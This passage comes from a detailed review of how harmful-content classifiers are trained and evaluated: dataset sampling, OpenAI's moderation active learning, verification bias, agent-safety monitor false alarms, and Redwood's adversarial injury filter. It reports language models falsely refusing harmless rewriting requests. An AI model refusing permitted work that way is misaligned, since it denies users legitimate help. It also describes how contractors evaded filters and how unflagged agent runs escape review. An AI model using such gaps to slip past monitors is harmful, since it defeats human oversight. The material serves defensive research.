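4. A tweet entered the pool if any one of the classifiers scored it above a chosen threshold.
5. They drew tweets at random from the pool until they had as many as they could afford to label.

The last step matters because labelling only the highest-scoring tweets had produced a less varied set of hateful tweets. Lowering the threshold in step 4 adds variety and reduces the proportion of hateful tweets.

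To measure the result, they used a quantity they call relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful tweets without a known hate word ÷ hateful tweets with one)

Rahman and colleagues' set of 4,999 tweets had a prevalence of 14.1% and a relative coverage of 14.6%, so about 13% of its hateful tweets contained no known hate word. For Founta's set they report 5.0% and 10.4%. Pooling thus did better on both measures, but the coverage figures are uncertain. Yin and Zubiaga's counts for Founta's set would give a relative coverage of 86%, although both teams drew on the same two public word lists, probably because they matched words differently. Rahman and colleagues also give Waseem and Hovy's set a relative coverage of zero, reasoning that all its tweets match hate words. But "MKR" is hardly a hate word, and Wiegand and colleagues found an abusive word in only 44% of that set's abusive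 tweets. Searching by slur left out abuse in plain words, but searching by topic can bring in plenty of it.

Rahman and colleagues trained BERT on four fifths of their tweets and tested it on the rest. It detected 54.6% of the hateful tweets that contained a known hate word and 26.7% of those that didn't. Their published scores are enough to calculate how many false alarms and misses it made.

| Test tweets | Hateful | Missed | Harmless | False alarms |
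|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hate word | 119 | 54 (45%) | 518 | 88 (17%) |
| Without a hate word | 15 | 11 (73%) | 294 | 11 (4%) |

A hate word made BERT more likely to flag a tweet whether or not the tweet was hateful. The recall figure for hateful tweets without a hate word is based on only 15 tweets, of which BERT caught four. Had it caught eight, recall would have been 53%, almost the same as for tweets with a hate word. The result is also only indirect evidence about keyword collection, because this BERT was trained on the pooled tweets. By the same arithmetic, its training set held only about 70 hateful tweets without a hate word, so these examples were still uncommon, though less scarce than before pooling.

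Pooling also leaves some of the gaps it is meant to fill, because a hateful tweet that none of the older classifiers recognises is no more likely to enter the pool than a harmless tweet they don't flag. Annotators also found it hard to agree on the labels, and their raw agreement was 72%. One example of hate in plain words is a jibe at Republicans for getting nothing done while holding all three branches of government, which many people would call ordinary political mockery.

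### The sampling method or the source

The datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differed in much more than how researchers chose the posts. Wikipedia editors, Twitter users and Facebook users write differently, and each team had its own labelling rules. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore compared random and topic-word sampling within the same source. They used the extended Wikipedia set and the 1.8 million forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had used. From each source, they drew some samples of 20,000 comments at random and others of the same size from comments containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They also drew samples of forum comments that all mentioned "Trump". They trained and tested a classifier within each sample and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

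| Source and sample | Abusive | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 1.0% | 47% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 0.8% | 61% | 52.0 |
| Forums, random | 8.1% | 1.0% | 77% | 33.7 |
| Forums, topic words | 9.3% | 0.8% | 82% | 28.9 |
| Forums, "Trump" | 13.6% | 1.8% | 73% | 38.9 |

Switching from random comments to topic words lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on the forums. Switching from Wikipedia to the forums lowered it by 32 points with random samples. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. Wiegand and colleagues had observed a larger share of abuse without abusive words in the focused sets, but Razo and Kübler found no sign that topic words have this effect. When native speakers checked an earlier version of the word list that Wiegand and colleagues had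 used, they rejected about half of it, including "aloof" and "gossip".

This is a good reason not to attribute every difference between scores on different datasets to sampling. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the football result. Razo and Kübler always tested a classifier on comments chosen in the same way as its training comments, and left the other combinations to future work. A classifier that had learned to treat "Trump" as a sign of abuse would therefore never be tested on comments from outside the sample, just as held-out tweets from Waseem and Hovy's set did not expose the false alarms on football. Their topic samples were also milder. At most 14% of the comments were abusive, compared with almost a third of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and the samples were not built around a few prolific authors.

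Tonneau and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of examples matters on real traffic. For each of the twelve languages and countries in their random sample, they compared the groups that existing datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets actually attacked. The best available detector performed better where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. Political hate was common on Twitter but rare in the datasets, and it was over-represented among the misses in ten of the twelve cases. The evidence is limited because there are only twelve cases, and in ten of them the best detector was Perspective, which Jigsaw did not build from these academic datasets.

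They also measured average precision, which is precision averaged over the range of possible thresholds. It was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because only 0.7% of the random tweets are hateful, so random guessing would score only about 0.7%. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were false alarms that were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that didn't target anyone's religion, race or sex.

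### Detectors based on large language models

A language model that follows a prompt has not been fitted to any of these labelled sets, so it need not share their gaps. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, compared the two approaches on three sets of hateful posts. They trained BERT on each set and tested it on the other two. On average, BERT scored a hateful post above a harmless one 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama-3-8B, given a prompt with two examples, did so 87% of the time. Llama's training data may have included these posts, but OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, did equally well. OLMo-7B also reached 87% on a further test from which the researchers had removed texts that matched its training data.

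On HateXplain, 35% of Llama's confident labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors were false alarms. Some of these posts were probably borderline, since Shubeli and colleagues counted posts as harmless when annotators reached no majority. They had also removed posts that most annotators considered offensive but not hateful, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related Llama model on HateXplain under different conditions, and the model ranked a hateful post above a harmless one only 56% of the time. Prompted models also did poorly on Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets. On those in English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average precision of 4.6%, compared with 10.1% for Perspective.

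Training a language model on one of these sets can bring the old weakness back. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned models on one set and tested them on four others. The table gives the share of pairs in which the hateful text scored higher.

| Model | Trained on | Same set | Average of other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HateXplain | 87% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HateXplain | 93% | 83% |
| Mistral 24B | HateXplain | 92% | 66% |
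| Mistral 24B | Measuring Hate Speech | 91% | 91% |

Larger models usually lost less than BERT, but Mistral lost more when trained on HateXplain. It lost nothing when trained on Measuring Hate Speech, a bigger collection with a wider range of targets and degrees of severity. Girón and colleagues also had each model answer ten narrower questions, such as whether a text dehumanises a group or merely quotes someone else's hate, and used a small decision tree to turn the answers into a verdict. With Mistral and the HateXplain labels, this method raised the average on the other sets from 66% to 90%.

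Single words still seem to set off false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two models that read images and text, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, judged a neutral meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbot filters on sentences from the web. Their decisions overlapped with those of a simple list of sexual words, but this may only mean that both caught sexual content. Stronger evidence comes from a sample of 500 sentences, in which two annotators would have kept 91% of those the filters flagged. The researchers chose the sample to include many disagreements between filters, so the figure overstates the problem in ordinary text.

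Filters also still miss hate expressed in plain words, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which describes veiled hostility as far harder to detect than explicit hate. These studies mostly tested small open models, well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may have lower error rates.

Hateful wording can also make a chatbot refuse a harmless request. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts without the hate. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Many of the refusals disappeared when the English texts were translated into Chinese, rewritten, and translated back, although the task was the same.

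## OpenAI's moderation filter: the current model picks what people label

Rahman and colleagues used a group of older classifiers to decide which tweets people should label. OpenAI used the filter it was building to choose texts for labeling, and chose again each time it trained a new version, which is a form of active learning. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the filter in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The filter scores texts for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, including both texts that people send to OpenAI's language models and texts that the models write. It also gives separate scores for three severe subcategories, including hateful threats.

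Some of these harms are rare in OpenAI's traffic. In a sample of prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so finding one hateful threat by random sampling would take about 5,900 labels on average. Public datasets contain more examples, but models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts are usually much longer and often include sample answers for the language model to imitate.

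### From traffic to labels

Markov and colleagues choose the texts for labelling as follows:

1. They draw a large number of texts from traffic at random, mask personal information, and score the texts with the current model.
2. They make three selections in parallel. One takes texts at random. Another takes texts at random from those that score above a threshold in some category. The last takes texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
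3. They combine the selections and sample from them again, giving each group of texts with the same metadata a weight proportional to the square root of its size.

The last step makes the labelled texts more varied. Markov and colleagues don't name the metadata they used, but if it were the customer's identity, a customer with 10,000 selected texts would get ten times the weight of a customer with 100, instead of a hundred times. People then label the selected texts, OpenAI trains a new model on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. The researchers changed the balance between the three selections over time, depending on which categories they most wanted to improve, but they don't give figures for that balance.

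The process needs a first model to do the scoring. The researchers struggled to find public examples of self-harm and graphic violence, so they had the language model GPT-3 write some from templates and labelled those.

### How much harm the selection found

To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues trained one series of models with it and another with random sampling. Both series began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 texts from traffic, chose about 2,000 of them and added these to the training set with labels. The table gives the share of chosen texts with each label and the approximate number this implies over three rounds.

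| Label | Random: share | Random: texts | Active learning: share | Active learning: texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 89 | 25.53% | 1,532 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 29 | 9.92% | 595 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 33 | 6.41% | 385 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 10 | 3.09% | 185 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 5 | 1.85% | 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 2 | 0.67% | 40 |
| Any harmful label | 3.4% | 206 | 40% | 2,428 |

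Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful texts, depending on the category. The largest ratio, for hateful threats, is the least certain because it compares 40 texts with about two. Still, a model can learn something about hateful threats from 40 examples and very little from two. After three rounds, the models trained with active learning performed better in every category on about 5,500 validation texts from traffic.

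### What a score of 0.5 means

The selection raised the share of hate from 0.17% to 3.09%. If it had depended only on the label, the base-rate formula would apply. The odds of hate are 0.0017 in traffic and 0.032 among the chosen texts, so every score would overstate the odds about 19 times. A score of 0.5 would mean about a 5% chance of hate in traffic, and a text would need a score of about 0.95 to have an even chance. (This leaves out the 6,000 public examples, which had their own share of hate.)

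Active learning violates the formula's assumption because it selects texts by their scores, which depend on their wording. An invented example with the same two shares of hate shows the difference. The current model scores 100,000 texts from traffic, giving 98,000 a score near zero and 2,000 a higher score. A team labels two random samples of 1,000 texts each, one from all traffic and one from the higher-scoring group. The table shows the average result.

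| Current score | Texts in traffic | Hateful | Texts labelled | Hateful | Share hateful in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 98,000 | 50 | 980 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Higher | 2,000 | 120 | 1,020 | 61.2 | 6% |

Overall, 0.17% of the traffic and 3.09% of the labelled texts are hateful, but within each group, the hateful share is the same in the traffic as in the labelled texts. A new filter that can tell the groups apart will correctly learn that 6% of the higher-scoring texts are hateful. The base-rate formula would wrongly reduce this to 0.3%, because the labelled harmless texts aren't a random sample of harmless traffic. About half of them come from the higher-scoring group, which supplies only 2% of harmless traffic. Many of the harmless texts in that group probably resemble hateful ones, and the filter particularly needs such examples in its training data.

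A perfect classifier trained on texts selected this way would need no correction, as with the comments from Wikipedia's blocked users. A real classifier can't distinguish every kind of text, so it treats some texts as alike even though they were sampled at different rates, and its scores come out too high for some of them. A text that scores 0.5 for hate therefore probably has between a 5% and a 50% chance of being hateful. OpenAI could measure the actual rate by checking a random sample of traffic with scores near 0.5.

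The example also shows that active learning corrects false alarms much faster than confident misses. When the current model wrongly gives a harmless text a high score, people are quite likely to label that text, and the next model can learn from it. Hateful texts with scores near zero can only be picked for labelling by the random selection. They make up 29% of the hate in the example's traffic but less than 1% of the labelled hate.

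OpenAI's audit of its labels has a similar gap, because it would not include a harmful text that both the labellers and the model had missed. In each category, auditors checked ten texts that the labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. Markov and colleagues had found random audits uninformative because nearly all the texts were harmless.

### The bias of active learning and its correction

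Training reduces the average loss on the labelled examples. If those examples are a random sample, this average is an unbiased estimate of any fixed model's loss on the whole population. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) proved in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate is generally biased when the examples come from active learning. It is usually too high, because active learning picks the examples that are hardest for a model. The researchers checked 15 well-cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

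Their correction gives each labelled example a weight:

weight = 1 + [(N − M) ÷ (N − m)] × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

N is the number of inputs in the pool, M is the number that people label, m is the example's place in the order of selection, and q is the probability of choosing it at that point. Under random sampling, every weight is 1. With 2,000 labels from a pool of 500,000, an example ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling gets a weight of about 0.1, and one a tenth as likely gets a weight of about 10.

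The correction removes the bias only if every unlabelled input has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the inputs closest to 0.5 gives all the others no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, as OpenAI's pipeline does. They also worked out what happens otherwise:

expected estimate = true average loss − (total loss on the ignored inputs ÷ N)

If a filter's confident misses have no chance of selection, the loss they cause disappears from the estimate, with or without the weights.

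Removing the bias did not always produce better models. In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the one that would have resulted from labelling the whole pool. In a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, they made results on test images slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A neural network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low, while active learning makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the model worse.

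They therefore recommend the weights whenever people use the chosen examples to measure a finished model, but are more cautious about using the weights to train neural networks. This caution fits Byrd and Lipton's doubts about importance weights. OpenAI trained its filter for at most three passes over the data, so weights could still have had some effect. But the only weights Markov and colleagues describe are the square-root ones, which are there for variety and don't undo the selection.

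### A measure without a threshold

Markov and colleagues report only the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't show whether active learning made OpenAI's filter more or less cautious. A perfect filter scores 1 on this measure, which is nearly the same as the average precision that Tonneau and colleagues used.

The area depends only on the order in which the filter ranks texts. If OpenAI lowered every score for hate by the base-rate formula, the order, and so the area, would stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, the filter would stop only texts that had previously scored above 0.95, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The reported gains therefore show that active learning improved the ranking, but they don't show how many false alarms and misses the filter makes at any particular threshold.

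Precision also depends on the share of harmful texts in the validation set, which Markov and colleagues describe only as samples from traffic. A random draw of 5,500 texts would contain about nine hateful ones, too few for a reliable measurement. If the researchers added harmful texts to the set, precision on it would be higher than in real use.

### "All immigrants" and the hash sign

Markov and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that the model had learned. They took training texts with high scores and removed one piece after another until the score fell below 0.8. On average, this shortened a text from 722 characters to 16, leaving roughly the words that the model relied on. They judged that about 97% of these remnants were real signs of harm. The rest included full stops and fragments of words that people had spelled with spaces between the letters. Because the method starts from high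 scores, it can reveal causes of false alarms but little about misses.

One of the model's shortcuts was the phrase "all immigrants", which it could classify as hate even with no other words around it. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, all from a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and 17 of them were harmful. The model also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#". Markov and colleagues think this is because many of their hateful examples came from academic datasets containing only short tweets. The "#" indicated a text's source, much as "football" did in Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

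Both shortcuts came from public data, and active learning could help remove them. If harmless texts with a "#" are common in traffic and score high, people will soon label some of them. Texts containing "all immigrants" may be too rare for this to happen quickly.

The researchers corrected some shortcuts with synthetic examples. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful example when the subject was a group of people and a harmless one when it was an object, such as a "black blanket". The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on traffic as they added this and other data.

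| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 labelled texts from traffic also added | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped with hate, the category they were designed for. Adding a smaller number of texts from traffic then helped much more, in all three categories, though the comparison somewhat favours these texts because the test texts also came from traffic. When the researchers added twice as many machine-written examples as they had labelled ones, without checking the new examples' labels, the model got worse.

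The templates show that an insult aimed at a blanket is harmless, but those Markov and colleagues describe include no harmless sentences about a group of people. Dixon and colleagues had added that kind of text to the Wikipedia comments. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

### OpenAI's later filters

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced this filter with one based on its GPT-4o model that can also check images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists public, licensed and user-provided material among the sources of training data. OpenAI built the set in repeated rounds, using anonymised real-world data, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. This is recognisably the earlier pipeline, but the document doesn't give the size of any part or the share of harmful examples. Its only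 accuracy figures are again areas under the precision-recall curve, such as 0.790 for hate.

In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had calibrated the scores to which the threshold applies, so that they better reflect the probability that a text breaks its rules. The company expects the scores to stay more consistent in future models. But such a probability is only correct for a particular mix of texts, which the announcement doesn't specify.

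The filter is free for other companies to use, and their traffic may be very different from OpenAI's. Suppose the scores for hate were exactly right at a base rate of 0.17%, and a forum where 5% of posts are hateful used the filter. If the hateful and harmless posts there otherwise resembled those in OpenAI's traffic, a post with a score of 0.03 would have an even chance of being hateful, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through many posts that were probably hateful.

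OpenAI also has a method called LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. Farquhar and colleagues most clearly recommend correcting for the selection when the data is used for evaluation, because there is no overfitting to offset the bias.

### When people review only what the filter flags

Most randomly chosen texts are harmless, so a team with few reviewers may want to stop sampling at random and review only what the filter flags. Harmful inputs that the filter passes then never get labeled. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its usual name. It uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that person. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the many fields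 with the same problem.

If a team adds the reviewed alarms to its training set, the harmless ones train the filter to pass similar inputs. The alarms include no examples of the kinds of harmful input that the filter always passes, so no new label trains it to stop them. Over several rounds of retraining, false alarms could fall while misses rise, and the team's records would show only the drop in false alarms.

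Weighting the labeled examples does not fix this problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. Farquhar and colleagues' condition suggests why, since unflagged inputs have no chance of being labeled and so there are no labeled examples of them to weight more heavily.

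OpenAI faces this problem with the monitor that watches its internal AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, human reviewers see only the interactions that the monitor flags as suspicious. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic without further targeted tests.

### False alarms from agent monitors

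Reviewing the alarms at least shows how many are false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted the false alarms from three families of agent monitors, which read records of agents at work and flagged some as unsafe. The first four rows are from the main tests, and the last two are from a larger follow-up test.

| Monitor | Test set | Alarms | Safe runs among them |
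|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 | ATBench | 56 | 30 (53.6%) |
| Granite Guardian | ATBench | 76 | 44 (57.9%) |
| AgentDoG | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 (45.4%) |
| StepGuard | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 (39.4%) |
| AgentDoG | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 213 (8.8%) |
| Granite Guardian | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 425 (26.1%) |

In the main tests, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false. Yan and colleagues call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the complement of precision (42.1% to 60.6%). Calculating the false-alarm rate would also require the number of safe runs that each monitor passed. The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on the test. For the same version of AgentDoG, it was 45% on TraceSafe and 9% on Agent-SafetyBench. This could be because Agent-SafetyBench has a higher proportion of unsafe runs, or because its safe runs are easier to recognise. Unsafe runs are presumably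 rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false if the error rates stayed the same.

The researchers wanted reviewers to see the likely false alarms first. They had 40 known-safe runs per setting and a larger number of unlabelled alarms. Existing methods, called positive-unlabelled learning, train a classifier on confirmed examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. But the monitor had passed all 40 known-safe runs, whereas the false alarms are safe runs that it had flagged. A classifier trained to separate the 40 runs from the alarms may therefore only learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions.

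Their method tries to get around this in several steps:

1. A helper classifier learns to distinguish the known-safe runs from the alarms. The boundary it finds is the one between what the monitor passes and what it flags.
2. The method shifts the numerical representation of each known-safe run towards that boundary, so that it looks more like a safe run that the monitor would flag. It relies less on the shifted version when the run has to move a long way.
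3. A second model learns to score the known-safe runs above the alarms. Alarms that already look safe count for less in this training, so that the model doesn't learn to push them down.
4. The researchers train three such models from different random starting points and take the median rank of each alarm. A final model learns from these ranks as well as from the known-safe runs.
5. They adjust the final order using similarities between alarms and known-safe runs from related tasks. The adjustment is larger for alarms on which the three models are likely to agree.

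A reviewer with time to check only 27 of the 510 alarms in the main tests would find 22.7 false alarms on average by following this order. The reviewer would find 17 using the best earlier method and 12 using the monitors' own scores, which is no better than the 12.6 or so expected from a random order. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, to judge each alarm again found 18, and a stronger model might well do better.

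In the larger test, the first 5% of the queue contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the best earlier method. More than half of the alarms at the front were still real. Yan and colleagues stress that a high place in the queue doesn't guarantee that a run is safe.

The method can save reviewers time, but it doesn't find misses and could hide them. Yan and colleagues suggest that runs which a cautious monitor confidently passes are reliable examples of safe behaviour. In their tests, the known-safe runs had been verified. If a team skipped this check, any unsafe runs that its monitor confidently passed would enter the training data as examples of safe behaviour.

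### Checking a random slice of the rest

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 agent runs, and reviewers find that 100 of them were harmful. Here are two possibilities for the 9,800 unreviewed runs.

| | Few misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful runs passed | 10 | 400 |
| Harmless runs passed | 9,790 | 9,400 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
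| Miss rate | 9% | 80% |

The reviewers' records are identical in both cases. From them, the team can calculate that the precision is 50% and, since most runs are harmless, that the false-alarm rate is about 1%, but it can't tell how high the miss rate is. If the team also reviews a random sample of 490 unflagged runs, one in twenty, it will probably find at most one harmful run in the first case and about 20 in the second.

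Such a slice gives only a rough estimate when misses are rare. Each harmful run in it stands for 20 in the full set, so finding one gives an estimated miss rate of 17%, and finding none gives an estimate of zero. Even if the monitor had passed 58 harmful runs, a miss rate of 37%, the slice would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A much smaller slice is almost useless, because finding no harmful runs among 40 random ones would be compatible with about 700 misses.

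Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias, because doctors usually confirm a disease only in patients with a positive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But at the same rates, all 500 patients would include about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and about 50 with normal scans, so the scan really detects about 57%. If the 40 biopsies had found 1 cancer instead of 5, the estimate would be 87%.

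A team could also review more of the unflagged inputs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weight the results by each input's chance of review. This saves labels only if the team still reviews enough of the lowest-scoring inputs. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results overall, from 34% in the highest tenth of scores to 0.6% in the lowest. They estimated how often a sick person would score higher than a healthy one. The true figure was 75%. Estimates corrected for the uneven verification were right on average, but mostly ranged from 58% to 86% across repeated simulations, making them about as uncertain as estimates from a study of 100 people with every result verified.

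## Redwood Research's injury classifier: training on examples found by attackers

A random sample of the inputs that a filter passes contains few misses when misses are rare. Adversarial sampling is a direct search for them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it to train a filter intended to almost never miss.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a task chosen as a stand-in for situations where one failure could be catastrophic. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The filter scores the new sentence and rejects it if it seems to describe an injury. The model then tries again, up to 100 times. An injury is any new harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

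### Where the training examples came from

Only 2.4% of random continuations described an injury. To find more injuries, the researchers wrote search rules, a form of focused sampling. One rule picked out passages that contained the word "sliced" and a weapon such as a sword, but no food such as bread. They replaced the last sentence of each passage with one from the language model and had people label the result. This gave them 166,210 labelled snippets, 10% of them injurious. They counted "unsure" labels as injuries and repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training, both of which tend to make a filter flag more text.

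Contractors then attacked the filter. They edited a passage until its score fell below 0.05 and submitted it if they thought it still described an injury. GPT-3 paraphrased the first batch to make more examples. For the last batch, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. People then relabelled all the examples and decided that many of the supposed injuries were not injuries.

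| Source | Snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories found with search rules | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers trained four classifiers, adding one batch of attack examples at a time. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing as many ordinary snippets as they added. Attack examples made up 11% of the final set, and the share of injurious snippets rose only from 10% to about 13%.

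### A threshold set by the quality of the stories

A false alarm does little harm in this task because the language model can write another sentence. The researchers therefore looked for the lowest threshold that left the stories about as good as before. Contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and the filtered text would win 50% of the time if the filter had no effect on quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this win rate stayed above 48%.

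The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, and the filters stopped about a quarter of harmless continuations. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.0018 would amount to counting a miss as about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms matter less here than in a chatbot, which would lose most of its users if it refused a quarter of harmless requests, because a reader of these stories just sees a different sentence.

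### Results on ordinary stories

To test the classifiers, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without using the search rules. Of these, 2,447 were injurious.

| Training set | Misses | False-alarm rate | Injuries per 100,000 sentences after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With contractors' examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
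| With paraphrases too | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted examples too | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The miss rates did not differ significantly, but with only two or three misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. False alarms changed little. Training on attack examples clearly did not make the classifier much worse on ordinary stories, but there is no sign that it helped there either. The first classifier, trained without attack examples, had already cut injuries from about 2,400 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, largely because its threshold was very low.

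### Why the failure rate differs from the miss rate

The last column gives the failure rate, which is the share of released sentences that describe an injury. The miss rate is the share of injurious sentences that the filter accepts (2 in 2,447, or 0.08%, for the final classifier). The share of injuries among accepted test sentences also differs from the failure rate, because each test prompt has only one continuation and drops out if the filter rejects it. In use, the language model generates another continuation if the filter rejects one, so almost every prompt ends up with a released sentence, including violent prompts for which the filter rejects most continuations.

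An invented test with one continuation for each of 2,000 prompts shows the difference.

| | Picnic scenes | Battle scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Injurious | 0 | 800 |
| Accepted by the filter | 900 | 100 |
| Injurious and accepted | 0 | 10 |

The classifier misses 10 of 800 injurious sentences, or 1.25%, and 1% of the sentences it accepts are injurious. But one in ten accepted battle sentences describes an injury, and when the classifier is in use, all 1,000 battle scenes get a sentence. About 100 of the 2,000 released sentences would therefore be injurious, a failure rate of 5%.

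Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by weighting each accepted test snippet:

weight = 1 ÷ (share of 100 fresh continuations of the same prompt that the filter accepts)

The failure rate is then the total weight of the accepted injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. In the example, each accepted battle sentence has a weight of 10 and each accepted picnic sentence has a weight of 1.11, so the failure rate is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%.

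In the real data, the weights ranged from 1 to 100, and the final classifier's two misses must both have had weights close to 1. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised its estimated failure rate from 2.2 per 100,000 to about 100 per 100,000. The researchers warn that their sample may well have left out a few such high-weight misses, so the true rate could be substantially higher than the estimate and its interval suggest.

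### Results under attack

Contractors also attacked the finished classifiers at their final, much stricter thresholds. The table gives the average working time they needed to find one failure, with 95% intervals.

| | Ordinary stories only | All attack examples added |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

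Training on attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught many of the examples that contractors had found to get past earlier classifiers. The examples that got past the final classifier were nearly as effective against earlier ones, which suggests that most exploited existing weaknesses and that the training had created few new ones.

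Still, needing half an hour to find each failure would not stop a determined attacker. The failures the contractors found did become less blatant. The worst of ten against the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the last only implied that someone's father had died. But only one researcher rated these small samples, and team members found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. Many of the contractors' examples were borderline, and pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack snippets in the test data, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

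### Attackers who supply only offensive messages

Ziegler and colleagues modelled their approach partly on work on abusive chat. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT model trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. In each of three rounds, online workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the current model marked as safe, and the researchers then retrained it. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 successes out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. Their messages contained little swearing and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

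All the collected messages were offensive, so the researchers mixed in nine times as many harmless ones from conversations between people getting to know each other. For comparison, they trained another model on offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier, mixed with harmless chat in the same proportion. The false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

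| Added to the Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia: false-alarm rate | Wikipedia: miss rate | Attack messages missed, of 300 |
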